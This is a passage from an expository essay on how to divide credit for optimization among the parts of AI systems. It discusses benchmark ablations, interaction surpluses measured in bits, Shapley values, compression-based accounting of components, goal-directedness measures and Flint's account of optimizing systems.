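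The random program did as well as the language model, cutting the running time from 22.07 to 2.47 milliseconds, while two versions of the agent reached 2.48 and 2.50. Its first draw happened to be the only large improvement among the five. But in two runs, only 3 and 10 of its 20 attempts were usable, compared with 11 and 14 for the language model. *AutoTuneBench* concludes that the model made the search more efficient but did not improve the final result, at least on tasks where any competent first proposal gets most of the gain. That conclusion is fair when the model is compared with a random proposer, but with no proposer at all the running time would have stayed at 22 milliseconds.

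*EvoGen-Harness* (2026) instead varied the model that its system uses to propose improvements to the software around an image generator. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the smaller Qwen3.5-27B or the stronger GPT-5.5 made little difference, and *EvoGen-Harness* concludes that the effectiveness comes primarily from its search procedure. The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that the procedure works with any of three capable models, because a capable model could still be responsible for much of the improvement.

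*CANTANTE* (2026) interprets a similar result more cautiously. It assigned credit to the prompts of a planner, a coder and a validator on a set of programming problems, and the validator's credit tracked the system's score most closely. One explanation it offers is that many versions of the planner's and coder's prompts are good enough. A coder could then get little credit even though the system would produce no programs without one.

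The most informative experiments vary both parts. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), a language model wrote programs for a problem in numerical computing, and an automatic verifier accepted or rejected each one.

| Search method | Programs accepted | Gain over random search |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 13.3% | |
| Language model without a record of earlier attempts | 16.7% | 0.3 bits |
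| ExtraTrees, a conventional machine-learning method | 23.8% | 0.8 bits |
| Language model with full feedback | 55.0% | 2.0 bits |

If we treat ExtraTrees as feedback without the language model, which is only roughly right, the surplus is 0.9 of the 2.0 bits, compared with two thirds of the gain in percentage points. Taking logarithms shrinks the surplus but does not remove it. The samples are small, and the language model without the record did not do significantly better than random search.

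Rewarding the parts of a system during training produces a similar pattern. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a planner divides up a task and workers carry it out. Accuracy on a set of questions was 47.00% at baseline, 47.60% when only the planner received credit during training, 48.00% when only the workers did, and 50.76% with the complete method. The two separate gains add up to 1.60 points, so the surplus is 2.16 of the complete method's 3.76-point gain, or 57% (56% on a logarithmic scale).

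Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five additions to an agent (planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own work). On questions that require combining facts from several documents, a model that adds up their separate effects explained 92% of the variance in scores. Liu infers that developers can assess each addition independently. But the additive model fits well largely because tools have such a large effect, raising the average score from 0.043 to 0.204. Elsewhere in the data, 18 of the 20 largest departures from diminishing returns involved additions that helped or hurt depending on which others were present.

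Liu also calculated exact Shapley values. Tools got 0.177 and planning −0.029, and the values for all five additions sum to 0.164. Liu reports that tools account for 70% of the value, but that figure counts the harmful additions' negative values as positive. Tools' share of the net gain is 108%.

### Components priced in bits

*Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) measures a component's value by the average number of bits it saves in sending a message. The sender and receiver share the same system, so the sender has to transmit only what the system can't work out for itself. For example, the model needed 9.83 bits per move to record chess games as ordinary text. When a program listed the legal moves in each position, the model needed only 6.55, so the list saved 3.28 bits per move.

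One argument for measuring optimization in bits is that success rates miss progress on hard tasks. A component that raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ looks useless on a chart of success rates, but it gains 90 bits. Bits are therefore helpful for comparing systems that are still far from working. Even with that gain, though, getting one success would still take about a thousand attempts on average.

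Qin and Zhang say that the savings from components added in a fixed order sum to the total, but that when components interact, each one's value depends on the order and the baseline. Their own results include an interaction. Giving a model relevant documents saved 18.29 bits per answer, and giving it irrelevant documents on similar topics saved 2.95. Giving it both saved 17.13, about 4 bits less than the sum and less than the relevant documents saved alone.

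The size of a saving also depends on the coding rules. In a task of generating proteins that meet a set of requirements, telling the system which requirement a candidate had failed raised the success rate from 68% to 98% and saved 375 bits per protein. Measured only by the higher chance of success, the gain is about half a bit. The saving is much larger because a success takes about 6 bits to record, while a failure takes more than 1,000 because the protein must be spelled out exactly. Most of the 375 bits were saved by preventing failures.

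### Which part does the optimizing

Another approach is to look for the part of a system that pursues the goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among *n* options, the measure is

max over β of the average of [log π_β(choice) − log(1/*n*)]

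where π_β is a model of a chooser that favours better options, more strongly as β increases. Fitting β means that a system can score above zero without being perfectly competent. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right to find cheese. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is 0.28 bits, and if it always does, the score is 1 bit.

To use the measure, a researcher has to pick which variable is the decision and which is the target. Everything else becomes the environment. In the example with sixteen routes, if the decision is the selector's pick, the selector scores 4 bits because it always picks the best of sixteen options, and the generator is part of the environment. If the decision is instead whether the generator lists all the routes or only one, the generator scores 1 bit because listing them all is the better of two choices. If it had four possible settings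 and always used the best, it would score 2 bits. These scores depend on how many alternatives we attribute to each part, and they don't divide the 4 bits between the parts.

MacDermott and colleagues say that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables and is best understood as the evidence those variables provide. They hope to apply it to the internal states of neural networks, where researchers would also have to choose the variables.

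Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure is objective, because it measures how well a formal model fits a system. They also point out that the method assumes one decision-maker in an environment that doesn't respond to it. When two mice look for the same cheese and each watches the other, the best move for one depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. The same difficulty would arise for two parts of a system that adjust to each other. Their conclusion means that a score of this kind is not an intrinsic share, but the scores can still be useful, since two researchers who agree on the variables and the model will get the same number.

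*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system without identifying an optimizer. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, if someone knocks down a wall at a building site overnight, the builders put it back. The system includes the builders, the materials and the site.

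Some of these systems have a recognizable engine. When a robot moves a vase, we can shift the vase and the robot will adjust, but small damage to the robot stops the process. A growing tree can't be divided this way. Its DNA does nothing without the cells that read it and the rest of the tree, which collects energy and water, so the DNA alone is not the engine. In Flint's view, natural selection is not the engine either, because it explains how trees came to exist but is not part of this tree.

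Flint applies this to a puzzle from the researcher Daniel Filan. A person trying to earn money would fail without a liver, so is the liver optimizing for money? Flint answers that the question of which part does the optimizing "does not in general have an answer", just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. We can only identify which parts the system needs.

This is close to Sober's view of Jane's height. Without a liver, the person would earn nothing, and comparisons with a diseased or transplanted liver would give other results. But the question of how much of the income the liver supplied has no answer. Flint's point is about whole systems, though, and does not rule out shares in every case. The two filters on the key board have definite shares of its 3 bits, whether or not either deserves to be called an optimizer.

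Flint's tests show a difference between the generator and the selector that the bits don't measure. Reversing the selector's rule would send every delivery by the longest route, while shuffling the generator's list would change nothing. So the selector determines which listed route is the target. This doesn't justify crediting it with more than half of the 4 bits, because without the list it would have nothing to choose from. The generator can also change the target by leaving the shortest route off the list.

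The shares of optimization also depend on when we start counting. Yudkowsky notes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their optimization once, whereas the program has to optimize each game separately. The finished program is something the programmers optimized if we include them in the system, but it is what finds the moves if we start counting once it is finished. A company deciding whether to keep the program can ignore when the count starts, because it only needs to know how well it would play with the alternatives.
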